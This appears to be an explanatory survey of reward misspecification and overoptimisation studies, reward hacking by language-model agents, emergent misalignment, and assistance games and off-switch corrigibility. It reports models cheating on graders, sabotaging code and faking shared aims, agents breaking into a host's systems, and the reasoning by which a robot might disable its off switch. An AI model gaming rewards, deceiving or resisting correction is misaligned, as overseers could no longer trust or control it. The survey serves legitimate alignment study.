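Training errors also make the theorems harder to apply, because the theorems assume that the agent fully maximises its proxy or gets ever closer to doing so. Training that stops early may leave a system short of the point where harm begins. If the content system had stopped with all four attributes at 5, it would have achieved the best possible result. But its designers would have seen only a proxy score of 10 that was still rising, and no sign that they should stop there.

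## What happens when AI systems are trained and tested on imperfect measures

The theorems show that optimising a proxy can do great harm, but we need experiments to find out how often it does. Two studies from 2022 shaped this experimental work. One compared agents of different capability, and the other steadily increased the optimisation pressure on a language model.

### More capable agents in four simulations

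Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine misspecified proxy rewards. Some gave an attribute the wrong weight, some replaced an attribute with a different measure of the same idea, and one measured an attribute in too small an area. They then varied the agents' capability, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

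In one traffic task, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short commutes, while the proxy favoured a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while agents with large ones stopped their cars on the slip road. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 might travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 might travel at 22, which raises the average to 20.9, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

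True reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it fell suddenly, because networks above a certain size behaved differently. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of the drop.

The other four proxies caused no such harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded agents for surviving without shooting, and larger networks flew better and so scored more points in the game, though some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. Under another Riverraid proxy, larger networks caused no problem, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

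One of the five failures depends on whose utility counts. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. The larger network's treatment still cost more overall, though a patient who cared mainly about health would have called it a success.

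The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in almost every case, including most of those that went wrong, so checking correlations would not have revealed the failures. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of an agent that people had already checked. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

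### Overoptimising a learned reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the same effect in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold* model. They used 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

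They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

R = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*

R = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

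The coefficient *α* mostly determines how fast the answers improve at first, and *β* determines how soon further optimisation makes them worse. The best-of-*n* score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The table shows the curve for *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, values chosen for illustration.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
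|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Independent normal noise alone would not make the gold score fall, so the researchers attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so their gold scores held up for longer. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

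Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons can also delay the decline. If optimisation proceeds in *k* equal stages, with retraining between them, the formula predicts an extra gain of *βd* ln *k*, so going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. This assumes the coefficients stay the same at every stage, which the researchers had not tested.

A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This differs from what Pan and colleagues found, but it rests on only two model sizes. The experiment also does not account for error in the gold model, which defines what counts as a good answer but may differ from what people want.

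### Later tests of the curve

The same rise and fall has appeared under other conditions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports the curve's shape more strongly than the logarithm in the formula.

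The 2022 experiment found no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In a simplified model, they proved that

gain in true reward ≤ *σ*√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2*p*M)})

Here *σ* is the spread of true rewards, *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence cannot raise this limit without more data. Adding data also brings sharply diminishing returns. If the best achievable gain is proportional to √ln *M*, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises that gain by only 40%.

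In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a curve based on √ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M fit almost as well, so the exact form can't be determined from that data. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and they leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

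*Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces overoptimisation mainly to the proxy's errors among the highest-scoring answers. In its calculations, a proxy with such errors can look acceptable while the trained model stays close to the original. But as the KL divergence between the two models grows, the rate at which the trained model's answers beat the original's collapses.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers also grew by an average of 86 words, with more citations and legal jargon. The decline started early. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, out of 476 steps. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only about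 0.007, so a low divergence does not rule out a large drop in accuracy.

### Whether capability makes it worse

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as agents grew more capable. Evidence from 2026 supports this prediction in some tasks but not in others.

Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, had language models design genetic circuits, which are sets of genes that compute simple logical functions inside a cell. Flynn scored the designs with a simulator that needs little compute, then evaluated them with more detailed models on properties such as how much they would slow the cell's growth. Claude Opus 4.5 found the simulator's highest-scoring design in 86.4% of runs, compared with 60.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But Opus's designs did slightly worse than Haiku's on the detailed models, by about 5% of the range between the best and worst designs. The confidence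 interval runs from 0.1% to 10.5%, so the effect may be very small.

Flynn also ran a control that scored the same selections with two detailed models. When the selections were scored on growth, which the simulator handled badly, more optimisation increased the loss from 0.56 to 0.67 of the range. When they were scored on how clearly the circuit's "on" and "off" signals differ, the design the simulator ranked highest was also the best one, and more optimisation reduced the loss from 0.31 to 0.20. The harm therefore came from the simulator's errors, and optimisation helped where those errors did not change which design ranked first.

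Coding agents show the opposite relation to capability. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents programming tasks with some tests they could use while working and others it withheld. Nearly all the models passed the available tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Stronger models had a smaller gap between the two sets of tests, though even the strongest had one.

These findings may be compatible. A program that does what the user wants also passes the tests, so a stronger coding model can get full marks without cheating, while a weaker one may need a shortcut. In the traffic task, an agent could get the highest average speed only by stopping its cars, and the stronger agents were the ones that discovered this. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) fits this explanation. It planted detectable exploits in text-based games, and across most of the models and games it tested, cheating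 increased as the games got harder. Instructions to obey the rules reduced the cheating but did not stop it. When models kept a memory from one game to the next, those that had cheated once tended to cheat again.

More training on the same reward is unlikely to help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reused the gridworlds described earlier, in which an agent sees one score while researchers track another that is hidden from it. Even without training on the task, language-model agents got high observed scores but did poorly on the hidden safety goals. Reinforcement learning did not correct this. Some behaviour that looked safe came from the agents misunderstanding the task.

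### When models cheat on the tests

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what models can do. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) points out that a benchmark score can stop reflecting real competence if a model can exploit the scorer.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a *time horizon* for each model, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives three time horizons, one for each way of scoring the runs in which the model cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust.

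How evaluators score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 57% if the evaluators discard those runs, and 40% if cheating counts as failure. The first two rules put the time horizon above eight hours, and the third puts it below.

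Rates of cheating vary widely. In 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, published a tracker with reward-hacking rates from 0.8% to 62.8% over 25 scenarios, so a developer could learn very little from an average about what to expect in a particular case.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

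### Loopholes in simulated regulations

Like reward functions, laws set thresholds and exceptions that only partly capture their purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated regulatory settings to test whether training would lead a model to exploit the gap between a law's rules and its purpose. Thirty-two came from real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. Liu and colleagues removed the corrections and used them as an answer key. They planted a loophole in another 20 settings, and the last 20 retold those cases in invented worlds.

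In each round, the model read the regulation and a description of how outcomes would be scored, then wrote a plan in ordinary language. A second model translated the plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out the consequences and calculated a score. Plans that broke a rule received no reward. Other plans received a larger reward if they ranked above the rest of the group, with a further bonus for beating the best score so far. When a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers' system added a rule against it before the next round.

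Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. Liu and colleagues compared it with methods that made the same number of attempts without changing the model's parameters. The results cover the 32 historical settings:

| Method | Known loopholes found | Share of its strategies that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Many plans in a single pass | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.8% | 79.3% |
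| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 90.9% |

Training helped, but the untrained model already found more than half of the loopholes in a single pass. Some of them may have been in its training data, since the researchers took these cases from news reports, forums and policy documents. The 20 settings with planted loopholes reduce this concern. In those settings, about a third of the trained model's distinct strategies matched no loophole in the answer key. Liu and colleagues count these strategies as novel, although some may not be real loopholes.

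The matching looks fairly reliable, because the language model that did it agreed with human judges on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. We know less about how far the results apply outside the simulation, because the reward for beating earlier scores after each correction pushes strongly towards new exploits, and real regulators and courts can consider a rule's purpose. The models' safeguards offered little protection, since they reacted mainly to openly harmful requests and rarely to a request to maximise a score.

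### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

It is tempting to describe all these systems as wanting a high score. Alex Turner argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His point concerns what reward does during training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm changes a system's parameters *θ* after each action by

Δ*θ* = *η* × R × ∇ ln *π*(*a* | *s*)

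Here *R* is the reward, *η* is a small step size, and *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s*. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, so a positive reward strengthens whatever processes in the system led to the action. The formula doesn't require the system to represent the reward or to aim for it.

Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward whenever a customer presses a button to confirm that a parcel has arrived. Training might produce a robot that tries to bring people their parcels, one that tries to get the button pressed, or one that tries to raise the number in its reward counter. As long as only customers press the button, all three behave alike and earn the same reward. If the robot never presses the button itself during training, training does not reinforce that behaviour. Turner concludes that a trained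 agent's goals depend on which behaviour the reward reinforced, and that designers cannot infer those goals from the reward function.

One part of this argument is weaker for language models. They have read about tests, graders and reinforcement learning before the training starts, so they don't have to discover by trial and error that they can please a grader. Working out how a task is scored and acting accordingly raises reward in almost every training task. The LessWrong post *anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that current training therefore probably converges on awareness of being evaluated and on reward-seeking, even where cheating is impossible. The post adds that developers also train models on good behaviour, which pushes against this to some extent. It compares this with people, who stubbornly expect little reward from stimulating their brains' reward systems directly.

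Turner's argument shows that training a system on reward does not automatically make it pursue reward, but it doesn't rule out that a particular system has that goal. To find out, researchers have to test the system where doing the task and getting a high score require different behaviour, and see which one it pursues. METR's finding about the July incident suggests that the agents were interested in the scorer, but it is one case, and motives inferred from agents' reasoning and actions are uncertain. Two studies by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, provide more systematic evidence.

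### When hacking spreads to other misconduct

In a November 2025 study, Anthropic researchers took a pretrained model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant and taught it about ways to cheat, through specially written documents or hints in the prompt. They then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a coding assistant, it attempted sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted in thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, this misconduct appeared at the exact point where the model learned to cheat.

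Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the misconduct persisted in tasks where it acted as an agent. Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting* all worked better. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt presents the cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the other misconduct. This suggests that the spread of misconduct depended on what the cheating implied about the model's character as well as on the reward.

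OpenAI had reported a milder case in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A model from its o3-mini family that learned to cheat on programming tests also became more deceptive about its use of tools. A comparison model that almost never cheated became less deceptive about its tool use during training.

Later attempts to prevent the damage have had limited success. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that portrayed reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This did not stop misconduct from spreading once the model learned to hack, so changing what a model has read is no substitute for framing the task itself. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that *character training*, which aims to give a model stable values, did not prevent reward hacking when the model was later trained on coding tasks that it could cheat on.

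### When hacking stays within graded tasks

Anthropic's August 2026 study, by Qi and colleagues, had a different result. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the researchers trained a version of Claude, called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated readily on benchmarks and other graded tasks. On alignment tests that involved no hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it.

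The researchers could get the model to engage in this misconduct by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. This is some evidence of reward-seeking, but only in certain situations. It also fits Turner's account, in which training strengthens behaviour in the circumstances where it was rewarded.

The studies differed in several ways that could explain the contrast. For example, the 2025 model began as a raw pretrained model, whereas the 2026 model was a version of Claude. Astral Codex Ten suggests another explanation, based on earlier work in which training a model to write insecure code made it generally malicious, unless the code had a harmless purpose, such as a class on computer security. Hacker Opus may similarly have treated cheating as part of passing its training, rather than as a guide to how it should act in general. This resembles inoculation without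 the prompt. The blog offers this explanation as a guess, and nobody has yet tested it by varying one difference at a time.

The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist distinguished *reflexes* from *goal-seeking*. Reflexes, such as a clickbait style, take no planning. He thinks they carry over from training into everyday use, while multi-step plans to satisfy a grader mostly do not, because such plans are useful only when there is a grader to satisfy. His evidence is his daily work with two models known for cheating on benchmarks, during which he saw plenty of annoying habits but no elaborate deception. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that the type of grader also matters. The blog interprets his comment to mean that models can hack an automatic checker but can only flatter or manipulate a grader that applies a loose rubric, and that they treat human users more like the rubric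 grader.

Even if the 2026 result holds for other models, it protects users only when a model can distinguish graded work from ordinary work. A coding agent at a company also runs tests, tries to pass them and gets feedback. If the agent mistakes this work for a graded task, its users may see the behaviour that researchers saw in Hacker Opus.

### Whether narrow metrics are the main fault

In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, published in The Korea Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI models cheat, flatter users and show overconfidence because developers train them on imperfect measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. He compares current models to a car with a powerful engine and faulty steering. He sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. He suspects that each new metric may distort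 the model's behaviour elsewhere, although he accepts that nobody can know this for sure. He recommends simpler metrics and applications limited to a single domain.

Much of the evidence supports the first part of his diagnosis. In Flynn's control, more optimisation did harm only where the simulator ranked designs badly. In *SpecBench*, programs that failed the hidden tests scored well on the visible ones, and the legal model's proxy reward rose as its answers got worse. The November 2025 study also supports his suspicion about distortion elsewhere, since training on coding tasks damaged behaviour unrelated to code.

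The August 2026 study counts against that suspicion, because Hacker Opus had learned from many bad metrics and still behaved normally when no grader was involved. Inoculation prompting also fits poorly with Acemoglu's account. It changed how far the misconduct spread while the model went on learning to cheat, so the metric alone did not determine the outcome. Capability also matters, since when Pan and colleagues enlarged the networks without changing the faulty proxies, some proxies became harmful only above a certain network size.

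His remedies have weaker support than his diagnosis. The Korea Times article gives legal work as an example of a domain in which a specialised model should be able to pursue its metrics without creating broader problems. That may be right about problems outside the law, but *Better Call Reward* shows how badly such a model can do at legal work itself. Simplifying a metric can also make the results worse. Average speed is a simpler metric than a combination of commuting time and smooth driving, but maximising it led the agent to leave its passengers on the slip road.

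## Learning the utility function from people

Designers who cannot write down the true utility function can try to have the agent learn it from people. The agent needs evidence, such as how people behave, which of two options they pick, or the utility function they tried to write. It also needs an assumption about how people's wishes lead to that evidence, and if the assumption is wrong, the agent will learn the wrong utility function.

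### Evidence from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. If a courier always walks round a lawn when crossing it would save a minute, a robot watching her can infer that she cares more about the grass than about saving a minute.

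People don't always take their best option, so most methods assume that they are *Boltzmann-rational*. The chance of choosing an option *c* is then proportional to

exp(*β* × EU(*c*))

where EU(*c*) is the option's expected utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If *β* is 0, she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she chooses the best option almost every time. This treats mistakes as noise that averages out over many observations, but many human mistakes are systematic. If a man eats cake every Friday and regrets it every Saturday, the method will find stronger evidence each week that he wants the cake.

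Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an agent could learn people's mistakes along with their preferences. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's biases. The agent knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and has to work out which reward function and planner produced it. Suppose a man eats salad from Monday to Thursday and cake on Friday. Each row of the table fits his behaviour perfectly:

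| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Good health | Sensibly, except that he gives in to temptation on Fridays |
| Poor health | As if he wanted good health, with the same lapse on Fridays |
| Salad from Monday to Thursday, cake on Friday | Perfectly |
| Anything but salad from Monday to Thursday, anything but cake on Friday | He always picks what he wants least |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed habit |

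A robot that accepted the first explanation might keep cake out of the house, while one that accepted the second would serve it all week. Further observation cannot show which explanation is right, because the robot already knows everything the man would do. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

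Scientists often choose the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The last three rows come close to this minimum, since each needs only that description and a few lines of code. The first row probably needs a longer program, because it has to include the details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

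Armstrong and Mindermann offer that last step as a conjecture, but a preference for simplicity would fail even if the conjecture were false. The second row is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the signs of the reward function and the planner, so simplicity is no basis for choosing between a plausible set of preferences and its exact opposite. This argument assumes a programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short.

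People nevertheless often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and which choices count as mistakes. Asking the man about the cake doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because his answer is also behaviour, and the robot has to decide how much to trust it. Designers therefore have to build in some assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few would be enough for an agent to infer the rest from data.

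### Evidence from comparisons

Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and usually interpret the choices with the *Bradley–Terry* formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the rewards of the two answers. The formula is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with *β* set to 1, and it depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1, people should prefer A in 1 / (1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%, of comparisons. If A's reward is 3 higher than B's, this rises to 95%.

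To fit a reward model, developers usually alter a language model to output one number for each answer. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.5 and the rejected one 1.0. It gave the person's choice a probability of 38%, so the loss is 0.97. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the first score relative to the second. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 62% and the loss 0.47. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can also score answers that nobody has rated. Developers can use these scores for reinforcement learning from human feedback, as described earlier.

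The formula treats all the choices as if one slightly unreliable person had made them. Suppose 60% of people want short answers and 40% want long ones. The best-fitting difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, the same as if everyone mildly preferred short answers. A model that maximises this reward will give short answers to everybody. The fitted reward also reproduces raters' systematic mistakes. If raters pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 70% of the time, the wrong answer's reward will be 0.85 higher, and collecting more comparisons only makes that estimate more precise.

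Recent work has not removed these weaknesses. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, Yan and Cheng (2026) survey image generators that developers optimise for learned scores of qualities such as human preference and visual appeal. They conclude that the scores capture only part of what people need, so raising them does not necessarily produce images that people like better. Developers usually combine several scores with fixed weights, but users' priorities vary from task to task and often become clear only after they have seen a few attempts. For example, a designer who wants a rough sketch to discuss with a client may keep getting polished pictures.

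Testing can miss this problem because, as Yan and Cheng point out, the automatic measures developers use to evaluate a generator may rest on the same assumptions as the score they trained it on. Both can then rise without any benefit to users. Yan and Cheng recommend checking the results with people too, but human ratings vary with the criteria, the participants and the study design. Their survey covers only image generators, so it provides little evidence about how often other systems fail this way.

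### The written function as evidence

An attempt to write a utility function is also evidence of what the writer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat its proxy as evidence about the situations the designers had in mind, instead of as a definition that holds everywhere. They assume that designers are more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the environment they are designing for:

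P(proxy | true utility) ∝ exp(*β* × V)

V is the expected true utility of the behaviour that the proxy produces in that environment, and *β* measures how good the designers are at choosing a proxy. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the proxy which utility functions the designers may have meant.

In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on a map with only dirt, grass and the target. She doesn't think about lava, so her function includes no penalty for it.

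The robot considers a range of possible true functions, which put different values on grass and lava. It works out how well the behaviour produced by Alice's proxy on her map would score under each one. A function that rewards walking on grass fits badly, because the proxy makes the robot avoid grass. Functions that penalise lava, ignore it or reward it fit equally well, because the map had no lava. The robot therefore learns a good deal about grass from the proxy but nothing about lava.

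The robot then has to navigate a new map that contains lava. Suppose reaching the target adds 20 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct path takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while the path around the lava takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or 10.

| Value of a lava square | Direct path | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6 | 12 |
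| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 26 | 12 |
| Average | 16 | 12 |
| Worst case | 6 | 12 |

A robot that maximised expected utility would walk into the lava, because averaging over the possible utility functions gives the same result as using a single average function, in which lava is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which goes around the lava. The robot's uncertainty about the utility function keeps it out of the lava only when combined with this cautious planning.

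In simulations where lava covered 5% of the new map, robots using this method entered the lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. In a harder version, the robot had no sensor for lava and worked from 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still helped, but both kinds of robot did worse if Alice's function relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

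The method makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a giant pot of gold. It also fails if none of the functions the robot considers is close to the true one. Worst-case planning also requires designers to choose a reference point, because rewards are relative and shifting each function's zero point by a different amount can change which plan has the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the most useful next step to be having the robot ask the designer about cases it is uncertain about.

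Designers can also supply more evidence at the start. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method in which they write a separate proxy for each of several environments, so each proxy has to work in only one. The method treats the proxies as independent evidence about one true function. However, the robot plans with the average of the possible functions, so the method would not protect it from lava that appeared in none of the environments.

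### Why an uncertain agent may defer

A robot that can consult someone doesn't have to avoid everything new. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes such a situation as a game, now usually called an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Both know which functions are possible and how likely each one is. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

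In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this idea to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot considering an action can act immediately (bypassing the switch), switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the delivery robot could save time by crossing a customer's lawn. It thinks there is a 70% chance that she would be glad of the quicker delivery, which would be worth 10 points, and a 30% chance that she would hate the damage, which would cost 20. Its options are worth:

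- Act immediately: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for the customer: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is best because the customer will stop the robot only when crossing would do harm. In general, if U is the utility of the action and the person always decides correctly, the value of waiting is the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off, and it is greater than both whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

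The robot has this reason to wait only if the customer's decision depends on what is good for her. It would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to a power cut that was equally likely to stop it whether or not crossing was welcome. Waiting is also worth less if the customer makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer in a fraction *e* of cases, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is better than acting as long as she is wrong less than 46% of the time. The table shows how this limit changes as the robot becomes more confident that crossing is welcome.

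| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect customer | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A confident robot therefore defers only to people who hardly ever make mistakes. This is sometimes the right behaviour. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

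They also analyse a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is normal, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its incentive to wait is

Δ = *σ*²S − |*μ*|C

S measures how strongly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its utility, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait. But making it less certain than its evidence justifies also makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

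In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person can first send the robot information about her preferences. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is still uncertain about her preferences.

Serving several people adds another difficulty, because each may gain by misleading the robot. If two neighbours share a delivery robot, whoever exaggerates the urgency of her parcels gets better service. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a game in which people first choose among options for themselves while the robot watches, and the robot then acts to maximise their total payoff. To mislead the robot, a person has to choose an option she likes less, so she has less reason to do it.

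### A robot that nobody can correct

An off switch only stops the robot. To redirect it towards the right goal, a person has to change its beliefs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that this can be impossible even if the robot updates by Bayes' rule. In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, A or B. At one point the person can place a block on the side, which suits both shapes, or on top, which suits only B.

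Suppose she wants shape A and places her block on the side. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that someone who wanted B would have chosen the side half the time. If its earlier belief in A was *b*, its new belief is

2*b* / (1 + *b*)

If *b* is 0.3, this comes to only 0.46, so the robot places the next block for shape B. Placing her block on top would have been even stronger evidence for B. If the robot starts more than two-thirds confident in B, she cannot get shape A whatever she does, and assuming she is more rational does not help.

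To solve this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she wanted B, she would have placed the block on top to make her goal clear, so when she places it on the side, the robot concludes that she wants A. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough whenever each goal has its own distinguishing action, and they tested the method on the block-building task.

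With this remedy, the robot will build A if someone who wants B puts her block on the side without thinking about the robot. Earlier researchers had doubted the approach for similar reasons. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate, and so gives them more control over the result. That control is an advantage if people can learn how the robot interprets their moves.

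### When deference ends

The robot in the off-switch game waits because it expects to learn something, but critics object that it may have better ways to learn. Suppose the customer with the lawn makes a mistake 10% of the time, so that waiting is worth 5.7 points. If the robot could disable its switch, watch her until it knew what she wanted, and then decide, it would get 7 points minus whatever it lost by watching. It would do this whenever that loss was less than 1.3 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could give the robot a reason to disable its switch.

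This objection is known as the problem of *fully updated deference*. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised it against the work of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Every utility function the AI considers possible wrongly values a universe full of paperclips, so it may ask people about colours but has no reason to accept a correction about paperclips.

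One reply is that an agent that has learned the true utility no longer needs correction, and obeying people would only add their mistakes to its decisions. This is correct if the true utility was among the functions the agent considered. But the paperclip maker would be just as confident after learning the colour, so people would need something other than the agent's confidence to tell the two agents apart.

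Another reply, based on Armstrong and Mindermann's result, is that if behaviour fits many utility functions, an agent that reasons correctly will never become certain of one. But this uncertainty gives the agent a reason to wait only if a person's decision could reduce it. A commenter in the forum discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is still information to gain, but does not find the objection from fully updated deference very compelling.

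Designers could also teach the agent, as a separate preference, that people want to be able to correct it. The agent would then have a reason to keep its off switch even after it had learned everything else. It would still have to learn this preference correctly, but that may be much easier than learning everything people value.

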